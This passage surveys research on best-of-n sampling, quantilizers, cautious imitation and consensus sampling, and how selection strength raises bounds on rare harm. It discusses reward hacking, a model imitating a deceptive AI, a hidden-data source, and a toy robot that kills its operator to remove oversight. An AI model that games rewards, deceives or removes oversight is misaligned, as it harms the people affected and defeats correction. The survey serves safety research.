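Best-of-16 sampling would also have been unlikely to produce the silent teacher. If Mixtral gave the silent pattern a probability of e^−20, or one in 485 million, best-of-16 over whole transcripts would return it at most once in 30 million selections. Reinforcement learning reached it because a KL budget of 20 nats is enough for a policy to produce a pattern that rare every time.

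The bound still holds, but it is n times the probability the model gives to harm. Knowing that the demonstrators are safe isn't enough to determine that probability, so it has to be measured on the model. The theorem gives reason to expect trouble in novel situations, which a test set is least likely to contain. A bound in terms of human conduct would require an imitator that never gives an action more probability than people do.

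### Imitation that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduces an imitator with almost exactly this property. The imitator keeps several models of the person and weights each by how well it has predicted so far. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model with substantial weight. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator hands the decision to the person.

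Suppose three models of a plumbing adviser remain, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Call a plumber | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pour in bleach, then vinegar | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ask the adviser | – | – | – | 0.30 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three models and recommend the bleach 4 percent of the time. The pessimistic imitator never recommends it, because two of the models give it zero probability. If any of the three models is correct about the adviser, the imitator is no more likely to give any particular answer on its own than the adviser is to give that answer.

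The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least a fixed fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If the correct model starts with weight w, the probability that it is always kept is at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this probability is at least 99 percent.

Cohen and colleagues point out that, as long as the correct model stays in the set, a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The inequality also restores the ratio limit, so for a single decision, best-of-n applied to the imitator's own answers causes harm at most n times as often as the person would. It also can't produce an action that the person would never take, however large n is.

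The guarantee is weaker over a long run, because the imitator sometimes acts alone and sometimes asks the person to decide. If it asks with probability θ, an action's total probability can reach 1 + θ times the person's, and these factors multiply from step to step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events very unlikely under the person remain unlikely under the imitator, but their upper bound on the probability falls only with the cube of a logarithm as the event gets rarer.

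The proofs assume that one of the models is exactly right about the person. They also require α to be well below that model's initial weight, which developers would have to estimate without general guidance. Requests for help become rarer over time because the expected sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But for two possible actions and the values of w and α above, the upper bound on that sum is about 4.8 × 10^15, so the imitator could ask for help at every step for quadrillions of steps without violating the theorem.

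It did far better in a small simulation. The imitator had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, starting from about half a million possible models. Over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which involved a client request, it asked the agent an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The possible models were set up to include the correct one, which nobody can ensure when the imitator is learning from a real person.

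Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and take the lowest probability they assign to each action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

Staying close to human behavior also limits what a system can achieve. One LessWrong commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that imitation may generalize as far as reward does. A third doubts this, because people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps toward it.

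*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that usually maximizes reward instead of imitating. At random moments, which become rarer over time, it lets a trusted mentor (a person or another AI system) act so that it can learn from the results. It also hands over control whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold, which is how it handles novel situations. The agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a simple event that has never happened before, the agent can't rule out that −L comes next, for the same reason that the Bayesian imitator can't rule out a change in behavior. If L is large enough, this possibility lowers the expected reward below the threshold and the mentor takes over.

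If L is at least 2^(K+C), the agent's own optimization is guaranteed never to trigger an event before a mentor does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L needed to prevent it. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and it treats harmless new events like dangerous ones. If it builds a successor without these restrictions, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor.

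### Agreement between several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that existing language models can run. It needs several models, k in total, and assumes that some number s of them are safe without knowing which. The program must be able to draw answers from each model and compute the probability that each gives to any answer. It then works as follows:

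1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the answer's probability under all k models.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the program rejects the answer, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2, and two of the models give a harmful answer a probability of 0.0001 while the third gives it 0.5. The third model will often generate that answer, but the program will accept it only 0.06 percent of the time. The program will accept an ordinary answer with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 90 percent of the time.

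For any set of harmful outputs, the probability that the program returns one is at most R times the average probability across the s safest models. This bound holds even if an attacker controls all the other models, and nobody has to specify in advance which outputs are harmful. R has the same role as n in best-of-n, since each extra round adds another chance to return a harmful output.

However, the program may return nothing. If a majority of the models are safe, how often this happens depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability any safe model gives to each answer. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the program returns nothing with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35 percent for R = 10. Lowering this bound to 1 percent takes R = 44, which raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' average.

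Long answers make this much harder. Two good models may phrase the same advice differently and give each other's exact wording a negligible probability, so Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation. Consensus sampling works better for short, constrained answers such as yes or no. The researchers tested it on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. It never returned a picture with a hidden number, and the share of prompts with no result fell from 37 percent at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12 percent, and the hostile source was deliberately simple.

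Consensus sampling protects against a model that differs from the others, but it does not correct for ways in which all the models differ from people. If all k models learned from similar text and give the same probability to the same simple behavior in a new situation, consensus sampling lets that behavior through. Prompts that break the safety training of many models at once cause the same problem.

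A developer could still use the method to supply candidates for best-of-n, and the factors R and n would then multiply. If the safe models cause harm once in a million answers on average, and R = 44 and n = 16, the chance of harm on that prompt is at most 704 in a million.

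## How many samples a task needs, and what that does to the bound

The number of samples a task needs depends on how rarely the model produces what the user wants. If one answer in ten solves the task, a few dozen samples are plenty. If only one in a million does, the task needs millions of samples, and the limit on harm grows in proportion because it equals the number of samples times the base harm rate.

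Let a be the probability that a single sample is both safe and successful, and let b be the probability that it is harmful but scores at least as well. Assume that all other answers are harmless and score lower. Drawing n = 1/a samples gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one safe success, and drawing n = 3/a gives about a 95 percent chance. The limit on harm is b/a in the first case and 3b/a in the second.

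### Three tasks with the same base harm rate

The three tasks below all have b = one in a million and differ only in how often the model succeeds safely. Each uses enough samples for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one safe success.

| a | Samples (3/a) | Limit on harm (3b/a) | Harm if harmful answers score the same | Harm if harmful answers score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
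| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | Vacuous | 50% | 95% |

If the scorer can't tell safe successes from harmful ones, the program in effect picks at random among the high-scoring answers it has drawn. The probability of harm is then

b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^n].

The first factor is the share of high-scoring answers that are harmful, and the second is the chance of drawing any high-scoring answer at all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for correct and incorrect answers that pass a check. Only the second factor contains n, so drawing more samples raises the chance of getting a high-scoring answer but doesn't change the chance that such an answer is harmful.

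If harmful answers score higher than safe ones, the probability of harm is 1 − (1 − b)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Even on the easiest task, which needs only 300 samples, an operator who drew 3 million would get a harmful answer 95 percent of the time.

Capping n doesn't solve the problem. With 300 samples, the limit on harm is 0.03 percent for all three tasks, but the chance of drawing a safe success falls to 3 percent on the second task and 0.03 percent on the third. A high-scoring answer on the third task is still as likely to be harmful as safe. Whether selection can be both useful and safe therefore depends on the ratio b/a, and n matters mainly because a small a requires a large n.

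Real scorers usually fall between these two extremes. Iyengar shows that when a program always picks the top-scoring answer, the share of its picks that are correct converges, as samples increase, to the share of correct answers in the highest score range that occurs. Suppose that on the easiest task, one answer in a million gets an exceptional score, and nine in ten of these exceptional answers are harmful. Best-of-300 rarely draws one, so it causes harm about 0.03 percent of the time. With 10 million samples, the program almost always finds one, and the rate of harm rises to 90 percent. A program that stopped at the first answer above an ordinary passing score would cause harm 0.01 percent of the time.

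A better scorer can lower b by giving harmful answers lower scores, but adding more judges of the same kind may not help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of math problems, fooled at least six of eight language model judges. A majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

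### Tasks that need many samples have worse ratios

Averaging *a* across tasks can badly underestimate how many samples a particular task needs. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 61 percent because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 samples per problem, also found many problems that the model solved only rarely.

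These hard problems also tend to have a worse b/a. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that language models wrote for short coding tasks. They drew samples until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether it was correct. A wrong program that passes the basic tests isn't always harmful, but it plays the role of b because the selector can't distinguish it from a correct one.

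In their simplified model, Llama 3.1 8B writes a correct program 87 percent of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58 percent of the total, and 13 percent of the time on hard ones. Every correct program passes the tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16 percent of the time. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, this rises to 42 percent, and on the fifth attempt it is 62 percent. For any one task, the share of passing programs that are wrong is the same on every attempt. Across all tasks, the share rises with the number of attempts because repeated failures suggest that the task is hard.

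Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern when people checked solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had accepted:

| Attempts the problem needed | Wrong, according to people | Wrong, according to the stricter of two language model judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% |

The language model judge flagged at most about half as many errors as people did. An operator who relied on such a judge would therefore greatly underestimate b.

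If a safe success is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −c, continuing to sample is worthwhile only when a is greater than c × b. With c = 4, the easy coding tasks meet this condition but the hard ones don't, so the best policy is to give up after a few failures. Stroebl and colleagues found that at c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if sampling was free. At c = 10, it was zero for almost every model. At lower values of c, the best number varied widely between model families, for reasons they could not identify.

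### Counting selection in bits

In best-of-1,024, the reward model influences the output only by picking one of 1,024 candidates. Specifying that choice takes ten bits, which is all that selection adds to what the language model would have produced anyway. Each doubling of the number of samples adds one bit and doubles the limit on harm.

In these units, 1/a samples amount to log2(1/a) bits, which is 6.6, 13.3 and 19.9 bits for the three tasks above. The limit on harm becomes vacuous at log2(1/b) bits, which is 19.9 for all three tasks. That leaves a margin of 13.3 bits for the first task, 6.6 for the second and none for the third.

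One critic argued in 2021 that this way of counting shows quantilizers to be a failure. The argument begins with a claim of equivalence: apart from a fixed number of extra bits, a quantilizer performs as well as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits. It assumes that the base distribution consists of random strategies, with those that have short descriptions more likely. The equivalence then has two halves:

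1. Consider the best strategy that anyone can describe in k bits. A random choice produces it about once in 2^k tries, give or take a constant factor. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−k therefore picks only strategies that score at least as well.
2. Write a fixed list of strategies by drawing from the base distribution with a pseudo-random number generator. The first few multiples of 2^k entries almost certainly include one from the top 2^−k. An optimizer can specify its position on the list in about k bits.

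The critic added that MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were generally dissatisfied with that approach. If a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a restricted output, they should be equally dissatisfied with it.

The equivalence is plausible, but it concerns scores, not harm, and the conclusion doesn't follow for a trusted base distribution. Using ten bits to select among 1,024 plans by careful people can only produce one of those plans, while using them to select among arbitrary computer programs might produce one that does something no person would consider. The fixed number of extra bits also affects safety, because if it is 20, the limit on harm changes by a factor of about a million.

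A reply to the critic used the example of a humanoid robot making coffee. Almost all random motor commands would leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer with random commands as its base would need an extremely small q to get any coffee. If people operated the robot by joystick and succeeded half the time, a quantilizer based on their actions could beat them with q = 0.25, which is only two bits of selection. Most of the performance comes from the operators' skill, and their ordinary good sense keeps b low. The criticism is much stronger when the base is untrusted or the task needs many more bits of selection than the base safely allows.

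Bits also give a measure of RyanCarey's objection about prompts: one with a probability of 10^−20 contributes 66 bits, far more than selection does.

### Unlikely authors

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn has doubts about quantilizing a language model because of the authors it might be imitating in the answers that harder selection finds. A single sample resembles the work of a random good person, so it is unlikely to cause a disaster but also unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Selecting from many samples could find the work of a biologist more capable than any now alive, or of a living biologist on the best day of their career. It could also find the output of a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist, because a model trained to imitate all kinds of authors may imitate that one too.

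Suppose that, in the three tasks above, one sample in a million imitates a deceptive AI and always meets the required standard. If one human-like answer in 100 meets a modest standard, only about one qualifying answer in 10,000 is such an imitation. If the standard is so high that only one human-like answer in a million meets it, about half the qualifying answers are imitations. Raising the standard makes selection more dangerous because it lowers a and leaves b unchanged.

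Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, raise a related worry about prompts. If a prompt describes a research result that is very unlikely to exist today, a model that predicts text well might infer that something strange produced it, such as a malign AI that had tricked people. They add that the problem might be limited, because the model could instead infer a world in which human research is further along. That would keep *a* from falling so far. The imitated AI would also have only the skill that the language model can reproduce, although Hubinger and colleagues warn against trusting even a human-level system that is doing its best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

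Neither work measures how often a language model imitates such an author, so the argument shows only that b/a could rise this way. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) gives a toy model in which the ratio rises for a different reason. A robot builds a tower one brick at a time, using normal or wobbly bricks, while a clumsy operator stands nearby. The operator will knock the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick, unless the robot first presses a button that kills him. At each step, the robot presses the button with probability 10^−20 and places a normal brick with probability one quarter.

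A safe success requires a normal brick at every step. Once the operator is dead, either kind will do, so the number of ways to finish the tower doubles with each remaining step. The ratio b/a is therefore about 4 × 10^−20 × 2^(number of bricks):

| Bricks in the tower | Harmful successes per safe success |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00005 |
| 64 | 0.7 |
| 75 | 1,500 |

If wobbly bricks are also acceptable while the operator is alive, the ratio grows only in proportion to the tower's height, and safe successes outnumber harmful ones until the tower has around 10^20 bricks. The danger comes from harmful actions that make the rest of the task easier, as gaining resources or removing oversight might. Best-of-n could not draw enough samples to finish even the 50-brick tower this way, since a is about 10^−30. Kwa's model assumes that training has already made success certain.

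### Replies to Jermyn

One commenter replied to Jermyn that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and were never meant to make generative models safer. Taylor's original title, as MIRI's announcement gives it, also offers a safer alternative to maximizers "for limited optimization". If a harmful answer had the top score on the first of the three tasks, a maximizer that searched all possible answers would cause harm every time, while best-of-300 would do so at most 0.03 percent of the time. On the third task, best-of-3-million would be hardly better than the maximizer.

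Similarly, *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) concludes that the method is useful only when doing somewhat better than the people being imitated is enough, and when some fairly common actions score much better than average. This means a can't be very small.

The same commenter expected an unsafe base distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering. That is right when b is already high, because even light selection is then risky. But the two problems are hard to separate on difficult tasks, because a value of b that would be negligible for a single sample matters when a is just as small.

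Jermyn also objected to the amount of computation required, since n samples provide only log2(n) bits, and suggested that training a larger model for longer would be more competitive. The commenter proposed training a new model on the selected outputs, so that a single sample would be enough. This would save computation but raise b along with a. If the scorer can't distinguish harmful successes from safe ones, even perfect imitation of the selected outputs leaves b/a unchanged.

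### Starting from a more capable model

A more capable model can reduce the need for selection. If a rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten, the number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of a safe success falls from 30,000 to about 30. The limit on harm would stay at 3 percent even if b became a thousand times larger. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o with any number of samples, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

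However, developers have usually trained the more capable model by reinforcement learning, which can raise b as well as a. The n-times bound doesn't cover this training, so the new model's harm rate has to be established from scratch.

Testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that a model gives when sampled many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, without trying to get around that training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully, and Olmo-3-7B answered 0.3 percent harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74 percent for Llama, 64 percent for Qwen and 18 percent for Olmo.

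Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers, and draw samples from that version. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The weighted average estimates the original model's harm rate. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. The estimate depends on an automatic judge of harm, and it is reliable only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original.

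Even an accurate estimate may not apply to a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to deceive the model, could change the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. If rewording raised b from one in a million to one in 10,000 on the task that needs 30,000 samples, and a stayed the same, the limit on harm would rise from 3 percent to 300 percent, which is vacuous.

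## How true quality changes as n grows

A larger n can make the selected answer worse as well as riskier. The quantilizer guarantee limits harm that the proxy score does not count. It does not cover whether selection improves what designers want the score to measure, such as the correctness of a solution. Experiments on best-of-n mostly measure this quality, because researchers can check thousands of math answers, while waiting for catastrophes is impractical.

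Quality and harm can change independently as n grows. Suppose best-of-512 raises a model's accuracy on math problems from 70 to 80 percent, and one unselected answer in a million does severe harm. If the harmful answers score highest, selection raises their rate to about 0.05 percent. A test of 1,000 problems would then contain 0.5 harmful answers on average, too few to visibly change the accuracy curve. Accuracy can also drop by ten points without any increase in harm, because the reward model gives high scores to long-winded wrong solutions that hurt no one. Accuracy curves are evidence about usefulness and how reward models fail, but they provide almost no evidence about rare severe harm.

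### Early measurements

Carey's 2019 quantilizer experiments were an early measurement of this kind. They used recordings of human players, with 901 attempts at the car task, 3,835 at Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and 380 games of pinball. In Hopper, the proxy score was how far the robot leaned forward at the ankle, while true performance combined how long it kept going with how far it traveled. In pinball, the proxy was the in-game score, and true performance was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate only the top fraction q of the recordings, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01.

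The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In the car task, a smaller q raised the proxy score but did not lift true performance above imitation. In pinball, even the proxy score showed no clear trend. A shortage of data may explain this, since the top 1 percent contains 38 recordings for Hopper but only nine for the car and four for pinball. Carey also warned that a network trained on recordings only approximates a quantilizer, so it may do worse than the theorem guarantees.

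The same measurement for language models needs a huge number of true scores, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then used a small model to select answers by best-of-n and the gold model to measure the true quality of those answers.

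True quality rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the change in true quality closely followed

d × (α − β·d),

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly overoptimization cancels it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

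| n | KL divergence (nats) | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 0 |

The gain in true quality disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so quality declines slowly as the program draws more samples. The limit on harm grows much faster, becoming about 160,000 times as large between the peak and the last row.

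True quality peaked higher with larger reward models and with more training data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A better base model therefore didn't make the reward model safer to optimize against.

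Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length stops helping. Random noise in the scores would not necessarily cause a decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is an increase in true quality, so quality would keep rising, but by less than the score.

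The setup measures disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered their language models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the formula might fail for models that can.

### How much selection the training data supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. If people have made M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in true quality is at most

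σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the selector can't do better than the best of those 2pM. The average maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is why the formula has this form.

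They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they took the highest true quality that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. With the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1 percent for M. But ln M explained 99.0 percent, so that experiment doesn't settle the exact form. With the two larger reward models, √(ln M) fit better than ln M.

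Either way, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in line with ln(pM), which for best-of-n means that n grows roughly in proportion to the data. An operator who followed this rule would use about 500 times as many samples with the larger dataset, which would also make the limit on harm about 500 times as large.

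### Why errors grow with the square root of n

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still make large errors on the answers it selects. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) calculated how large these errors can be. They define ε as the root-mean-square difference between an answer's score and its true quality, over answers drawn from the base distribution.

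They then ask how far best-of-n falls short of some better way of answering the prompt. Let true quality run from 0 to R, and let C measure how much that better strategy departs from the base distribution, as the average probability ratio of its own outputs. If n is large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The part that falls as 1/n reflects the risk that none of the candidates is good enough. The part that rises with √n reflects errors in the reward model, and it follows from the n-times bound:

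1. Squared error is never negative, so it can serve as the cost in that bound.
2. Selection can therefore raise the average squared error from ε² to at most n·ε².
3. Taking the square root gives √n × ε. The average size of an error can't exceed its root-mean-square value, so this limits the average error too.

With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the second part is √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.5, up to constants. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 5 points in 100 on ordinary answers could become 50 points on selected ones. With R = 1 and C = 2, and ignoring the constants, the two parts compare as follows:

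| n | Risk of missing good answers | Reward model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Errors of this size can occur. Suppose that 99 percent of answers have a true quality of 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining 1 percent have a true quality of 0.01, but the reward model scores them 0.51. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then 0.05. A single sample has an average quality of 0.495, but best-of-100 returns an overrated answer 63 percent of the time, which lowers the average to 0.19.

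Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For any n above a small minimum, there is a problem where the shortfall is about √n × ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, best-of-n can't in general guarantee a shortfall smaller than about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method can reduce it to about ε when C is small. For ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001.

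For rare severe harm, the original n-times bound is much stronger than the square-root version. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, harm counts as 1, and the reward model doesn't detect it at all. The average squared error is then one in a million. For n = 100, the square-root formula gives a limit of 1 percent, while applying the n-times bound directly to harm gives 0.01 percent. The square-root version is useful for ordinary quality, where errors in either direction matter and can't all be treated as rare.

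### Separating computation from selection

Huang and colleagues designed a method that sets the amount of computation and the strength of selection separately. It aims to maximize the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. The ideal ratio for an answer is then

max{0, (score − λ)/β},

with λ chosen so that the ratios average 1 under the base distribution. An answer that scores below λ is never returned, and above λ the ratio rises in a straight line. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, λ is 0.9. The method then returns only answers from the top tenth, with ratios that rise from 0 at the bottom of that tenth to 20 at the top.

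The program approximates this distribution in three steps:

1. Draw n answers and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Go through the answers and accept each one with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest possible ratio.
3. Return the first accepted answer, or one further draw if none is accepted.

Once n is large enough, drawing more samples only makes the approximation to the ideal distribution more accurate, so the guarantee on quality doesn't weaken as n grows. The ideal distribution also has a fixed limit on harm. With scores between 0 and 1, it can't make any response more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as the base model does. For β = 0.1 that limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under an exactly optimized KL penalty of the same strength.

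Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. These are the changes in accuracy relative to a single sample:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
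| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The margin of error is about one point for each figure, so the method clearly helped only with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favors the method, since the researchers picked the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suggest the differences are small because a math answer is either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal for such tasks. Grading whole proofs might show larger differences.

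### The threshold where more selection hurts

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as n grows:

| Pattern | What happens as n grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Quality keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Quality rises, then falls |
| Reward "grokking" | Quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Quality keeps falling |

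They call the n at which quality peaks the hacking threshold.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores might come from a more expensive reward model. HedgeTune first converts each proxy score to its quantile u. Best-of-n gives quantile u a density of n·u^(n−1), so average quality is the integral of r(u) × n·u^(n−1), where r(u) is the true quality at that quantile. The algorithm then looks for the n where the slope of this average is zero:

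∫ r(u) × (1 + n·ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1.

Suppose r(u) = u − u^20. True quality then rises with the proxy score up to about the 85th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The average quality under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20):

| n | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.16 |

True quality peaks at n = 4.5, so four or five samples are best. Best-of-20 is no better than a single sample, even though its typical proxy score is far higher.

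Quality can change direction more than once as n grows, even when the true reward has an upper and lower limit, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can't. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9th. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is 9 percent for n = 1, 72 percent for n = 20, 31 percent for n = 300 and 99 percent for n = 5,000. The four patterns cover every case only if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, an operator who finds one peak can't assume that it is the highest, or that quality will keep falling beyond it.

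In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy score misleading only for the top answers. When those were the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Tuning avoided the decline in cases where true quality rose before falling, but the best setting was not to select at all when selecting by the proxy score always lowered true quality.

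The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the best. Its largest probability ratio equals the average number of draws, so its limit on harm is the same as for ordinary best-of-n with n equal to that average.

### What the highest scores consist of

At large n, quality depends mainly on what produces the highest scores. If large errors are common enough, they will produce most of those scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied this problem for models trained with a KL penalty. If errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values quickly become very rare, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are more common, some models achieve arbitrarily high scores but are no more useful than the base model.

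A heavy tail makes this possible because a tiny change in probability can greatly raise the average score. Suppose the base model produces an output scoring above 100 million once in 10^16 draws. A model that produces such an output once in 10,000 answers, and otherwise behaves like the base model, has an average score at least about 10,000 higher. Its KL divergence from the base model is less than 0.003 nats, and the quality of its other 9,999 answers is unchanged.

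Best-of-n would need at least a trillion draws to make that output so common, but it can select for errors instead of true quality at much smaller n. If the errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to true quality, then as n grows, the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to have scored highest because of one large error, and its expected quality falls back toward the base average. "Catastrophic" in the title of Kwa and colleagues' 2024 paper refers to losing this benefit of optimization and doesn't imply severe harm. The existing reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might differ.

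The tail can also vary between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* estimates it separately for each one. It uses the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly the largest values in a sample thin out. The method then adjusts a penalty that ranges between KL and chi-squared divergence, so that it favors high-scoring samples more strongly when the tail is light and more cautiously when it is heavy. It consistently outperformed best-of-n and methods with a fixed degree of caution on math, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

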